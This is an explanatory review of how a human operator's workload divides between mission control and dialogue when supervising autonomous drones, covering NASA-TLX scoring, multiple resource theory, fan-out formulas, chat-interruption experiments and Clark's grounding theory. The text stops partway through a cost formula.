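# How an operator's workload divides between mission control and dialogue when supervising autonomous vehicles

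## The operator's two tasks: running the mission and communicating with the system

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals and steps in when necessary, while the machines handle their own moment-to-moment movement. For example, an operator might mark an area on a map, send three drones to search it and watch how the search goes. Flying a drone by joystick, by contrast, is manual control. Operators supervise underwater vehicles, planetary rovers and driverless cars in much the same way, usually from a distance.

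An operator supervising autonomous vehicles has two jobs, mission control and dialogue. Mission control means monitoring the vehicles, deciding what should happen next and redirecting them. Dialogue covers everything the operator and system exchange to understand each other, whether by speech, text, mouse clicks or symbols on a display. Both jobs use the same person's time and attention. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), proposed that the interface should take on more of the dialogue as the mission gets harder and hand some of it back when little is happening.

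### What a supervisor does

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, which *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists in order. The operator plans a course of action, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if it goes wrong, and learns from the result. The cycle can repeat many times in one mission, and a poor plan or careless instruction leads to more monitoring and intervention later.

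How much the operator does in each role depends on the level of automation. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. One system can sit at different levels for different functions.

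Autonomy is attractive because it could reduce the number of operators needed. In *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) observed that a single vehicle such as the Predator drone still typically needed several operators, while designers wanted one operator to handle several vehicles. They also warned that watching an automated system can be more demanding than controlling it directly. Newer designs still leave the larger choices to people. In *Mission management in human autonomy teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich describe an interface for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit, in which people define objectives and set priorities.

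### SMAART, a simulated airbase

Saget and her co-authors developed their proposal using SMAART, a prototype in which one operator supervises about a dozen simulated helicopter-type drones guarding a simulated airbase.

The drones patrol without a central plan. The software divides the map into cells and keeps a number for each, which the designers call a digital pheromone, after the scent trails of ants. As a drone passes, it resets the cells around it to a fixed maximum. The numbers then shrink steadily, so a low number marks a place no drone has visited for a while. Each drone heads for the lowest number within its range. A second pheromone marks alarms. When a drone or a ground sensor detects an intruder, this pheromone spreads from the spot and nearby drones follow it towards its source.

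The operator handles the work that needs an overall view. Each drone reacts only to its surroundings, so the swarm can miss a patch of ground, and the operator has to notice this and send drones there. The operator can also raise a zone's priority, which makes the pheromone there evaporate faster and brings drones back sooner. Once there are alarms, the operator judges which are false and which belong to the same intruder, and can steer chosen drones by placing beacons on the map.

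Legras, Glad and colleagues (2008), in *Partage d'autorité dans un essaim de drones auto-organisé*, tested the system with eight naval cadets, each supervising ten drones for fifty minutes. The session began with a quiet patrol, followed by a false alarm and then six intruders arriving in three pairs. An average of 2.1 intruders reached their target with a cadet in charge, compared with 3.4 in about a dozen runs without an operator. The cadets' benefit to the patrol itself was less clear. Some did slightly better than the drones alone and some slightly worse, although all eight thought human intervention useful. Three cadets sent so many drones after intruders that they left much of the base unwatched. One of the three stopped every intruder, but the other two each let three through, the joint worst result.

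Eight cadets is a small sample, and the trial compared having an operator with having none, not different forms of dialogue. Still, the cadets complained that drones they had sent to a spot drifted away once the alarm pheromone there ran out. The interface had no command for keeping a group of drones within an area, so the cadets had to repeat their orders in the middle of a chase, even though they had already made the decision.

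### Task load, workload and situation awareness

Task load is what the work demands, such as the number of alarms per minute or drones to watch. Workload is the mental effort those demands require of a particular operator. The distinction goes back to work at NASA in the 1980s, when Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. Workload depends on the task, the circumstances, and the operator's skill and perceptions, so two cadets facing the same six intruders can have quite different workloads.

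Hart and Staveland point out that operators who believe the load is excessive may behave as if overloaded even when the demands are objectively low. They may drop tasks, respond hastily or settle for a worse result. A system that counts alarms therefore measures task load and can only infer workload from it.

Performance suffers when workload is too high (overload) or too low (underload). Hooey and colleagues call defining these boundaries objectively a continuing challenge. They also divide mental workload into the effort of perceiving, processing information and responding. Dialogue can require all three, since the operator has to notice a message, work out what it means and answer it.

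Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition describes it, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A SMAART operator who sees an alarm appear on the north fence has reached the first level. The operator reaches the second by recognising that the alarm belongs with two earlier ones and probably marks the same intruder, and the third by expecting that intruder at a particular hangar in a few minutes, early enough to put drones in the way.

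Researchers can test situation awareness by stopping the action and asking questions. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) used this method with online workers and seven people who had experience flying drones. Participants watched videos of drone missions, which were paused after a drone had explained its behaviour, and then completed a questionnaire about the situation. A test like this can identify an operator who feels comfortable but has lost track of events, which a workload rating alone would miss.

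### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

The usual way to measure workload is to ask the operator. Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, is the standard tool, and its name is slightly confusing, because what it measures is workload in the sense used above. The operator rates six things from 0 to 100:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, meaning how rushed the pace felt
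- performance, where a low number means the operator did well
- effort
- frustration

In the full procedure the operator also compares the six scales in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale is the operator's choice, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

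In an invented example, an operator finishes a chase and rates temporal demand at 90, mental demand at 80, effort at 70, performance at 40, frustration at 30 and physical demand at 10. The weights, in the same order, are 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 1,060 ÷ 15, or about 71. A plain average of the six ratings would be 53.

Many researchers use the plain average, known as the raw TLX, because it is quicker. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found a gap of similar size in real answers. The seven people who completed the full procedure averaged about 65 with weights and 52 without, though this is a very small sample. Sandra Hart's own later review, which they quote, covered 29 studies that compared the raw version with the original, and found the raw version sometimes more sensitive, sometimes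 less and sometimes the same. A score of 60 in one experiment and 50 in another may therefore differ only because they were calculated differently, so comparisons within one experiment are safer.

Workload ratings are reasonably stable. When Hart and Staveland repeated one study after four weeks, the correlation between the old and new ratings was 0.83. But they stress that there is no objective standard for checking a workload rating, and that people can report only what they remember of the task.

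A single workload score for a whole session doesn't show how much of the load came from the mission and how much from the dialogue. Frustration, for example, may come from the intruders or from the menus. Hart and Staveland found that weights collected separately for the parts of a complex task could distinguish the parts' sources of load, so researchers can ask separate questions about mission and dialogue. They can also keep the mission constant, change only the dialogue, and compare the scores.

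### Two planes of activity

The idea that dialogue is an activity of its own comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied how people use language to do things together. Saget and her co-authors quote a passage in which Clark and Adrian Bangerter distinguish talk that advances a shared activity, such as making dinner or operating a ship, from talk that manages the conversation itself, including who speaks when and whether the other person has understood. Trouble with either can cause trouble with the other. Clark and Bangerter write that "basic joint activities are primary, and dialogue is created to manage them".

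In a companion paper, *Cooperative Ground Operator Interface for the Next Generation of UVS* (unmanned vehicle systems), Saget, Legras and Coppin list four kinds of exchange that an operator's interface has to handle.

| Kind of exchange | From and to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Operator to vehicles | Send the two nearest vehicles to patrol a zone |
| Decision support | Decision software to operator | The intruder at the north fence seems to be heading for hangar 2 |
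| Managing the interface | Operator to interface | Show the power lines and zoom in on the alarm |
| Managing the dialogue | Operator to interface | "Do not disturb me for the next two minutes" |

The last example belongs entirely to Clark's second plane. It doesn't move a drone or change the map, but an operator handling an intrusion might need it badly. A command belongs mainly to the first plane, but it also takes some effort in dialogue, because the operator has to express the decision in a form the system can interpret.

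The two tasks are hard to separate in practice. When an operator clicks on a drone and then on a hangar, choosing the drone is mission control and the clicking is dialogue, but both happen within a second of each other. Saget and colleagues conceded that interaction was "barely distinguishable" from command and control in the systems of their time. They expected it to become a larger and more visible burden as operators switched between more vehicles, data streams and decision aids.

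### The 2008 proposal

The main premise is Clark's ranking of the two planes, in which dialogue exists to serve the mission. On this premise, the operator and system need to understand each other only well enough for the purpose at hand, and perfect understanding would be wasted effort. Clark uses the term "grounding" for the process of reaching that level of understanding. Since the operator's attention is limited, a harder mission leaves less of it for dialogue. The companion paper therefore recommends that the interaction become simpler as the mission becomes more complex, and vice versa.

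A part of the interface called the interaction manager would apply the rule. It decides what to tell or ask the operator, when, and in what form. For example, if an order could refer to either of two buildings, the system might propose the more likely one during an intrusion, so that the operator only has to confirm it. On a quiet night, it might ask the operator to clarify the order.

Saget and colleagues give two reasons why the system in that example should not always do the extra work, even when it can. An operator who only ever says yes or no can lose track of events. By making an effort in quiet periods, the operator also learns the system's vocabulary and abilities, which makes quick exchanges possible later. Part of this reasoning comes from research on the side effects of automation.

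The rule rests on two separate assumptions. One is that operators have limited capacity, so a busy operator needs relief. The other is that giving an idle operator more to do brings later benefits through practice and involvement. An experiment could easily support one assumption and refute the other, but neither of the two papers contains such an experiment. In 2008, Saget and colleagues presented a design plan for extending SMAART, including a scheme for sorting its situations into four levels of load.

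For the rule about opposite movement, they cite Mouloua, Gilson and Kring (2001), *Workload, Situation Awareness, And Teaming Issues For Uav/Ucav Operations*, a four-page conference paper on military drones, including armed ones. According to its abstract, the paper covers the three issues in its title and draws on existing human factors research to offer recommendations and implications for training. The abstract mentions no new experiment and does not contain the rule. The citation therefore supports the rule only weakly, as expert advice, and measurements of operators at work have to come from elsewhere.

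Four claims in the proposal are open to that kind of test:

- Mission control and dialogue compete, so that effort spent on one leaves less for the other. If operators could follow a spoken message and watch the map at no cost to either, there would be little to balance.
- Time pressure, the time the work requires divided by the time available, shifts the balance between them. A form of dialogue that suits a quiet patrol would then be the wrong one during an intrusion.
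- A system can estimate the operator's load accurately enough, and early enough, to act on it. The SMAART plan relies on recent commands and alarms, which are signs of task load.
- Adapting the dialogue to that estimate helps the operator more than a well-designed interface that stays the same, even after counting the cost of getting used to one that changes.

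## How the two tasks compete for time and attention

An operator can't read a message from a drone and study the map at the same time, because both need the eyes. The operator may be able to listen to the message while studying the map. Psychologists have two main accounts of what happens when someone listens and looks at once, and these accounts lead to different advice about dialogue.

### One queue or several resources

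Single-channel theory, which dates from the 1940s, holds that people process one demanding task at a time, so a second task has to wait. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) takes the strict version to predict that doing two tasks that arrive together takes as long as doing them separately, and that a second task waits longer the earlier it arrives during the first. If redirecting a drone takes ten seconds and answering a question takes eight, the operator needs eighteen seconds for both, in either order. A question that arrives two seconds into the redirection waits eight seconds, and one that arrives six seconds in waits four.

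In laboratory experiments, when people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response comes late, and the delay grows as the signals move closer together. The psychologist Harold Pashler traced this delay to choosing a response rather than perceiving the signal. On his account, an operator could hear a question while redirecting a drone but couldn't settle on an answer until they had finished redirecting it.

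Something similar, called cognitive lockup, can happen over minutes. Wickens and colleagues describe an experiment by Moray and Rotenberg in which people supervised four simulated thermal systems. One system failed, and a second failed 75 seconds later. Participants took much longer to notice the second failure than the first, apparently because they were still dealing with the first.

Multiple resource theory starts from the fact that some pairs of tasks go together better than others. Driving while listening to the news is easier than driving while reading it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, a summary of the theory from 2008, distinguishes mental resources in four ways:

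- by stage: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response
- by code: spatial work uses different resources from verbal work
- by sense: hearing uses different resources from seeing
- by visual channel: focal vision, which people need for reading and recognising symbols, differs from ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field

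Two tasks interfere most when they share these resources. Using different ones helps but doesn't make the second task free.

Wickens gives a way to score the interference between two tasks. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. These two scores are added together, plus one point for each of the four distinctions on which the tasks overlap, so the total runs from 0 to 8. In an invented example, an operator is planning a route on the map (2) when an easy question arrives (1). If the question appears as text, both tasks involve perceiving and thinking, both use the eyes and both need focal vision, so the score is 3 + 3 = 6. If the operator hears the question instead, the tasks overlap only in perceiving and thinking, and the score is 3 + 1 = 4. If the spoken question is about positions, such as which of two hangars is further east, both tasks are also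 spatial, and the score is 3 + 2 = 5.

The two theories therefore differ on whether an operator can keep planning on a map while listening to a message. On the strict single-channel view, speech saves the operator a glance away from the map, but the operator still has to stop planning to listen. On the multiple-resource view, the operator can take in a short spoken message while working on the map. Speech loses some of this advantage when the message is spatial, as many messages about vehicles are.

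Most of the evidence favours speech, with some exceptions. Wickens and colleagues cite a 1980 review in which 13 of 18 studies found better performance when two tasks used different senses, particularly when the alternative was two displays far apart. They also describe an experiment in which people kept a moving symbol on target while making decisions. Spatial decisions disrupted the tracking more than mental arithmetic did. But a voice can also pull attention away from a visual task. In another experiment, hearing air traffic control instructions rather than reading them on a screen made participants worse at flying and watching for traffic, and less accurate in handling the instructions.

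The scoring method can be used to compare two designs, but Wickens stresses that it can't be used to judge whether either is acceptable. It also can't predict which of the two tasks will suffer. In a driving simulator, a version of the model accounted for 98% of the variation in drivers' responses to hazards and 92% in their performance on a second task inside the car. It failed to predict how well they stayed in lane, partly because drivers protected that task from interference.

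### Flying one drone or two

Wickens and colleagues tested these theories on 36 student pilots and later published the experiment as a journal article (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005). Each pilot flew one simulated mission with a single drone and another with two. A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes. The pilot had three jobs: flying to given coordinates and describing what the camera showed there, finding one camouflaged target along each leg, and watching four gauges for system failures. Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad.

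The pilots worked in three groups of twelve. The baseline group steered by hand and read everything on the screen. A second group also steered by hand, but heard spoken instructions and an alarm when a gauge showed a failure. The third group read everything on the screen, but typed in each destination and let an autopilot fly there.

| Result | Drones | Baseline | Speech and alarms | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
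| Camouflaged targets found | One | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| | Two | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Gauge failures noticed | One | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| | Two | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | One | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| | Two | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |

Sound helped pilots with the information it carried. With one drone, pilots who heard alarms noticed failures in half the time the baseline group took, and adding a second drone barely slowed them. With one drone, they also asked for their instructions to be repeated less often, 1.8 times per leg compared with 2.9 in the baseline group. But sound didn't help them find targets. They scored lower than the baseline group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

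The autopilot had a wider effect than the speech and alarms. When flying two drones, pilots with the autopilot found nearly twice as many targets as the baseline group, partly because a drone that stays on course passes over more of them. But they also found 79% of the targets that appeared on screen, compared with 52% in the baseline group. By taking over part of mission control, the autopilot therefore left pilots more attention for the search. The speech and alarms, which changed only the dialogue, made messages easier to catch but didn't free enough attention to improve anything else.

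Neither theory explains all of the results. When jobs on the two drones overlapped, pilots on average took longer than the two jobs would have taken separately, which is even worse than single-channel theory predicts. Wickens and colleagues attribute the extra time to switching back and forth. But pilots with audible alarms could deal with a gauge failure on one drone and inspect a target on the other in less than the combined time, so they must have done some of the work in parallel. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test. The data also contradict the strict prediction about waiting, because a second job that arrived earlier didn't wait longer. The pilots seem to have alternated between the drones instead of finishing one job first.

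Wickens and colleagues also tested a simpler theory, in which all tasks draw on one general pool of effort. They rated how demanding each task was and added up the ratings, without distinguishing visual from auditory tasks. Across the six combinations of group and number of drones, these sums correlated at 0.93 with the share of targets found, but at only 0.18 with the time to notice a failure. Whether the alarms were visual or auditory did affect that time.

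Motivation may also have played a part. In an earlier version of the experiment, sound gave no such help to pilots who were busy inspecting a target, which is a sign of cognitive lockup. This time it did, and the researchers attribute the change to the small cash prizes they had added for the best performers. They suggest that lockup is partly a choice. However, the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

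Wickens and colleagues conclude, with heavy qualifications, that one person can control two drones. The pilots completed the basic mission but missed more targets, even with an autopilot that never failed.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

The competition also shows up in simple arithmetic. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops too low. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as:

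fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a vehicle runs unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time: 20 to decide what it should do next, and 10 of dialogue to give the order and check that the system has interpreted it correctly. The operator can serve four other vehicles during the 120 seconds before the first needs attention again, so one operator can handle five vehicles, a fan-out of 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

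Suppose the dialogue takes 25 seconds, perhaps because the operator must answer two questions before the system acts. The decision is no harder and the vehicle is just as autonomous, but the interaction time is now 45 seconds. The fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 45 + 1, or about 3.7, which in practice means three vehicles. An operator who kept all five would have 225 seconds of work every 165 seconds, a time pressure of about 1.4.

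Even these numbers are optimistic, because an operator at full fan-out is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying a 70% limit reduces the example's 5 vehicles to 3.5 and its 3.7 to about 2.6.

### Vehicles that wait

The basic formula describes an ideal operator, who notices every problem at once and never has two on hand together. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that vehicles spend waiting:

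fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell treat as a loss of situation awareness. If each vehicle in the example spends 10 seconds in the queue and another 20 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3. With the longer dialogue, it drops to 2.6.

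When one operator supervises several vehicles, an extra fifteen seconds of dialogue with one vehicle lengthens its interaction time and can keep another waiting up to fifteen seconds longer. The same is true when driverless cars queue for a remote assistant.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, queueing averaged 35.0 seconds, and waits caused by not noticing a problem averaged 263.7 seconds. Late noticing made up 63% of the three combined in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits from the harder session in the formula reduced the predicted number of vehicles by 36% to 67%, depending on the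 kind of decision support.

One of the four kinds of support highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested schedule changes to spread out the work. Participants who had this help spent so much time perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on this work, found that this support produced the worst performance of the four. A version in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds performed best on several measures, but it also led to more cases of a drone destroying a friendly target.

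Only three people used each kind of support, so the differences between the kinds are uncertain. The figure for late noticing is also indirect. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed whenever it was present and the operator was doing nothing, which would include cases where the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it but had not yet touched the mouse.

Even with the waits added, fan-out assumes identical vehicles that work independently, whereas in SMAART an order to one drone changes which cells the others visit. It also uses average times, although problems tend to arrive in clumps. In the group with the scheduling advice, most of the queueing came from a few long queues late in the harder session, when several difficult changes of plan coincided. Cummings and Mitchell also couldn't isolate the time an operator needs to understand one vehicle's situation again after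 dealing with another's.

The formula also adds decision time to dialogue time, which assumes that an operator can never do both at once (the single-channel assumption). If an operator can listen to one drone's report while redirecting another, the true limit may be higher than the formula gives. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could actually handle.

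The formula is even less useful for predicting how well the mission goes. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) covered 53 sources for the Canadian defence research agency. Giving an operator more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but its effect on performance was inconsistent.

### Answering the chat first

When two tasks compete, the operator has to do one of them less well, and the student pilots chose sensibly. With a second drone, they steered as accurately as before and described their assigned targets just as well, but their search for camouflaged targets got worse. According to Wickens, the theory has yet to explain what drives such choices. In a laboratory, the instructions often determine which task people put first, but elsewhere interruptions and sounds can draw them away from the most important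 one.

Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, found that this can also happen in a laboratory, despite clear instructions. The participants were 42 Navy personnel using a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that operators can redirect in flight. Their main task was to monitor the missiles and send them to new targets when the situation changed. One screen showed a map, and the other held a table for comparing missiles and a chat window. Including chat was realistic because it was a primary means of communication between Navy ships during the Iraq war in 2003.

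A simulated superior asked participants questions in the chat window during both quiet and busy periods. They had to say, for example, how many targets the missiles had already destroyed, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. Cummings used the time a participant took to answer as a measure of how much mental capacity was left over from supervising the missiles, and the correctness of the answer as a measure of situation awareness.

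The experiment depended on participants treating the chat as their lowest priority. They heard repeatedly during training that redirecting missiles came first and that they should answer questions only when nothing else was going on. Many became absorbed in the chat anyway and answered every waiting question before turning to an urgent redirection.

Cummings then checked whether this was associated with worse performance, scored by the speed and accuracy of decisions. Participants counted as "chatty" if they were still answering a question ten seconds after a notice that a missile needed redirecting. Being chatty correlated with a lower score (r = -.292, p = .008) and remained a significant predictor in a regression that included the experiment's other main variables (beta = -.218, p = .015).

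The correlation is modest, accounting for about 8.5% of the variation in scores. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design, and it doesn't show that chatting caused the poor scores. People who found the missile task difficult may have turned to questions they could answer. The two measures also overlap somewhat, because anyone still typing ten seconds after an urgent notice has probably already lost time on the decision. The analysis presumably counted more than one session per person, since a correlation of -.292 with 42 independent observations would give a p-value of about .06 rather than the reported value.

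Regardless of those statistics, many trained personnel did the less important task first, even though they knew which one mattered most. The chat may also have interfered with the situation awareness it was meant to measure. Situation awareness, as judged from the chat answers, did not differ significantly between quiet and busy periods. Cummings suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough, but also that the chat window had caused some participants to lose track of the missiles.

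Outside the laboratory, such an interruption can be fatal. Cummings cites a 1987 Northwest airliner whose crew was partway through a checklist when air traffic control called with an updated clearance. The crew never finished the checklist and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting. The crash killed 154 passengers and crew.

The Navy participants had instructions to put the mission ahead of the dialogue, the same priority that Saget and colleagues propose, but many of them didn't keep to it. This is a problem for an interface that passes on every question as it comes up, because it relies on the operator to ignore the unimportant ones. Cummings proposed that software hold messages back until the operator is only monitoring, but warned that the operator may later need a message that looks irrelevant now to make sense of an emergency.

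## How operator and system reach understanding, and who bears the effort

Holding messages back spares the operator some dialogue, but not all of it. A system can't carry out an order it hasn't understood, and establishing what the order meant takes effort. Designers can partly choose whether that effort falls on the operator or the software.

### One command, from speech to waypoints

In an example from Saget and colleagues, an operator tells the system to send the two nearest vehicles "to this zone" while pointing at the map with the mouse. The drones can't act on that sentence. They need waypoints, the coordinates they should fly through in order. The interface gets from the sentence to the waypoints in three steps:

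1. Detection: the microphone and mouse pick up the words and the pointing.
2. Interpretation: the software works out that the operator wants a patrol, which zone the pointer marks and which two vehicles are nearest. It then divides the zone between them.
3. Conversion: the software turns each half of the zone into a path that one vehicle can follow.

Each step can fail. Background noise may drown out the words, the operator may use a word outside the software's vocabulary, or the pointer may rest on the border between two zones. Even a clear command may lack information needed for the conversion, such as the first waypoint, and the system then has to prompt the operator for it.

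In a non-understanding, the receiver detects that it couldn't interpret the message, whereas in a misunderstanding it interprets the message wrongly without detecting the error. For example, if the pointer is near a border and the software picks the wrong zone, two drones patrol the wrong place and nothing prompts a question.

Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Collaborative model of interaction and Unmanned Vehicle Systems’ interface*, treat non-understandings as a normal part of conversation and misunderstandings as the only real communication errors. Their model handles non-understandings but leaves misunderstandings to a separate recovery process, which they don't describe. This is a serious gap because an unnoticed misunderstanding could send a drone to the wrong building.

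The system can help the operator catch a mistaken order by showing what it understood. A full confirmation such as "OK. Sending UV2 to building B213" takes longer to read than a bare "OK", but it gives the operator a chance to notice that B213 is the wrong building. A route drawn on the map does too. A bare "OK" does not, although Saget and colleagues give it the same value as the full confirmation as a sign of understanding.

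### Understanding well enough for the purpose

People have the same problem with each other. According to *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a speaker only presents an utterance, and the listener still has to accept it by giving some evidence of having understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. He hadn't succeeded in asking his question until she understood it.

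Grounding, the process of reaching understanding, ends when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

Clark and Brennan distinguish four listener states: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing correctly, hearing but not understanding, and understanding. A listener can be in different states for different parts of a sentence. An interface that tracks the state of each part can prompt the operator for only what is unclear, such as the zone in a command.

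People usually look for positive signs of understanding rather than assuming that silence means success. The sign may be an "uh huh", continued attention or a next step that makes sense. Two drones turning towards the right zone on an operator's map would be a wordless sign of the last kind.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made it useless. Likewise, a drone's coordinates need more careful confirmation than a request to look around the hangars. Time pressure can also change how much evidence people want, as a later section explains.

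Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of planning and producing the message, the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both bear the rest, including those of delays and mistakes. One side can therefore save effort by shifting it to the other. An operator who says "send someone over there" saves a few seconds of planning, but the software then has to work out who and where, or ask.

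Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed in *Referring as a collaborative process* that people try to keep their combined effort low, a principle known as least collaborative effort. A rough description followed by a quick correction can take less work overall than a perfect description.

They tested their account on eight pairs of students. A screen separated the students in each pair, and both had the same twelve abstract figures, made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle. One student described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and they did the task six times. The describers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One describer first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". The share of figures that the second student placed after a single plain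 description, without further discussion, rose from 18% to 84%. Only 2% of placements were wrong.

This supports one part of the 2008 proposal, that effort spent on a shared vocabulary makes later exchanges easier. But the students had no other task, and they kept referring to the same twelve figures. An operator who learns names for buildings during a quiet patrol may need to describe something new during an intrusion.

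The principle also needs adjusting when one side is a machine. Adding the two sides' effort together makes sense when both are people, but the software's effort uses none of the operator's attention, so the operator's share matters far more. If effort were the only concern, the software should do everything it can. Saget and colleagues argue that it should sometimes do less so that the operator stays aware and practiced.

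### Reusing each other's words

Psychologists disagree about why descriptions get shorter. Clark explains it through "conceptual pacts", temporary agreements between particular partners about what to call something. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod put more weight on priming, in which hearing or using a word makes a person more likely to use it again. In their interactive alignment model, as Saget and colleagues describe it, two speakers grow alike in their words, sentence structure and even accent and speed of speech, and because this happens automatically, it adds nothing to the load of the conversation.

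The tangram results alone can't settle the matter, since the describers might have shortened their labels simply from having used them before. *Unconfounding Common Ground* points out that many experiments on shared knowledge could have come out the same way under a simpler theory. A proper test has to keep the information constant and vary only whether the two people share it. An older experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, cited by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, counts against the repetition explanation, because speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

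Both theories imply that an interface should reuse the operator's own words. If an operator asks whether there is a vehicle near the hospital, the system can answer that there are three vehicles near the hospital, without switching to a grid reference. Saget and colleagues treat the two theories as complementary, with priming supplying low-effort, ready-made expressions and Clark's process of negotiation following if one of them fails.

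### Accepting a description without believing it

Saget and colleagues object to one part of Clark's theory, its reliance on mutual belief. A description is mutually believed only if each partner believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They argue that mutual belief is hard to compute and that relying on it leaves a single, complicated strategy for every message, whereas people switch between simple and complicated ones.

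Their alternative rests on a distinction from philosophy. Belief aims at truth, while acceptance aims at a goal. In slightly simplified notation, their central expression is:

Acc(i, p, g): agent i accepts pairing p in order to achieve goal g

The pairing p connects a meaning with an expression, such as a phrase, a gesture or a symbol on the display. The goal g is that the other party can interpret the expression, interprets it correctly, and can proceed with the mission.

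Suppose an operator calls a building "the tower", but the system's map lists it as a water tank. If the two sides could use only descriptions they both believed, the system would have to correct the operator or change its map. If they need only accept a description, the system can treat "the tower" as a name for that building and send the drones there, leaving the map unchanged. It can also repeat a phrase simply because the operator has just used it, or respond to a few keywords without modelling anyone's beliefs. All of these methods fit the definition, which doesn't specify how either side arrives at a pairing.

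This flexibility can cause confusion when the shift changes, because the new operator may not know which building "the tower" is. The model also doesn't determine which strategy to use at a given moment, a problem that Saget and colleagues left for later work.

### Dividing the effort

If an operator says "Send UV2 to the building" and there are several buildings, the system has four possible replies. Saget and colleagues rank them from the most effort on the system's part to the least:

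- propose a meaning: "Do you mean the building north of the airport?"
- ask which one is meant: "Which building?"
- ask for the whole order again: "Please rephrase."
- postpone the matter because something more urgent has come up, such as an intruder

For the first three, the operator's effort runs in the opposite direction. The operator answers a proposal with only a yes or no, answers a question by describing the building, and rephrases by composing the order again. Postponing takes almost no effort at the time, but someone has to remember to return to the order.

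The operator and the system can also put more or less work into producing and interpreting messages. The table below lists Saget and colleagues' main strategies, from simplest to most complex. The examples are invented and involve a building that the operator calls the fuel depot and the system calls B213.

| Strategy | What it takes into account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | A few recognised words | The system picks out "patrol" and "depot" and ignores the rest |
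| "Selfish" | Only one's own knowledge | The system says "B213" |
| "Cooperative" | Only the other side's knowledge | The system says "the fuel depot" |
| Mutual awareness | What both sides have access to | The system says "B213" only once the operator has shown that they know the name |
| Perspective taking | What the other side thinks is shared | The system takes "that alarm" to mean the one the operator thinks both have registered |

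People could go further and reason about what the other party thinks they think, but they rarely do. They tend to use the simplest strategy that works. When the system is "selfish", the operator has to be "cooperative", because one of them has to translate. A later section covers systems that choose a strategy based on the operator's load.

### When a guess costs less than a question

Proposing a meaning is the most helpful reply only if the proposal is usually right. Suppose that confirming or rejecting a proposal takes the operator 3 seconds, answering "Which building?" takes 8 seconds and rephrasing the order takes 12. These numbers are invented. If a wrong proposal leads to rephrasing, it costs 3 + 12 = 15 seconds. For a system that guesses right with probability p:

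average cost of proposing = 3 + 12 × (1 − p)

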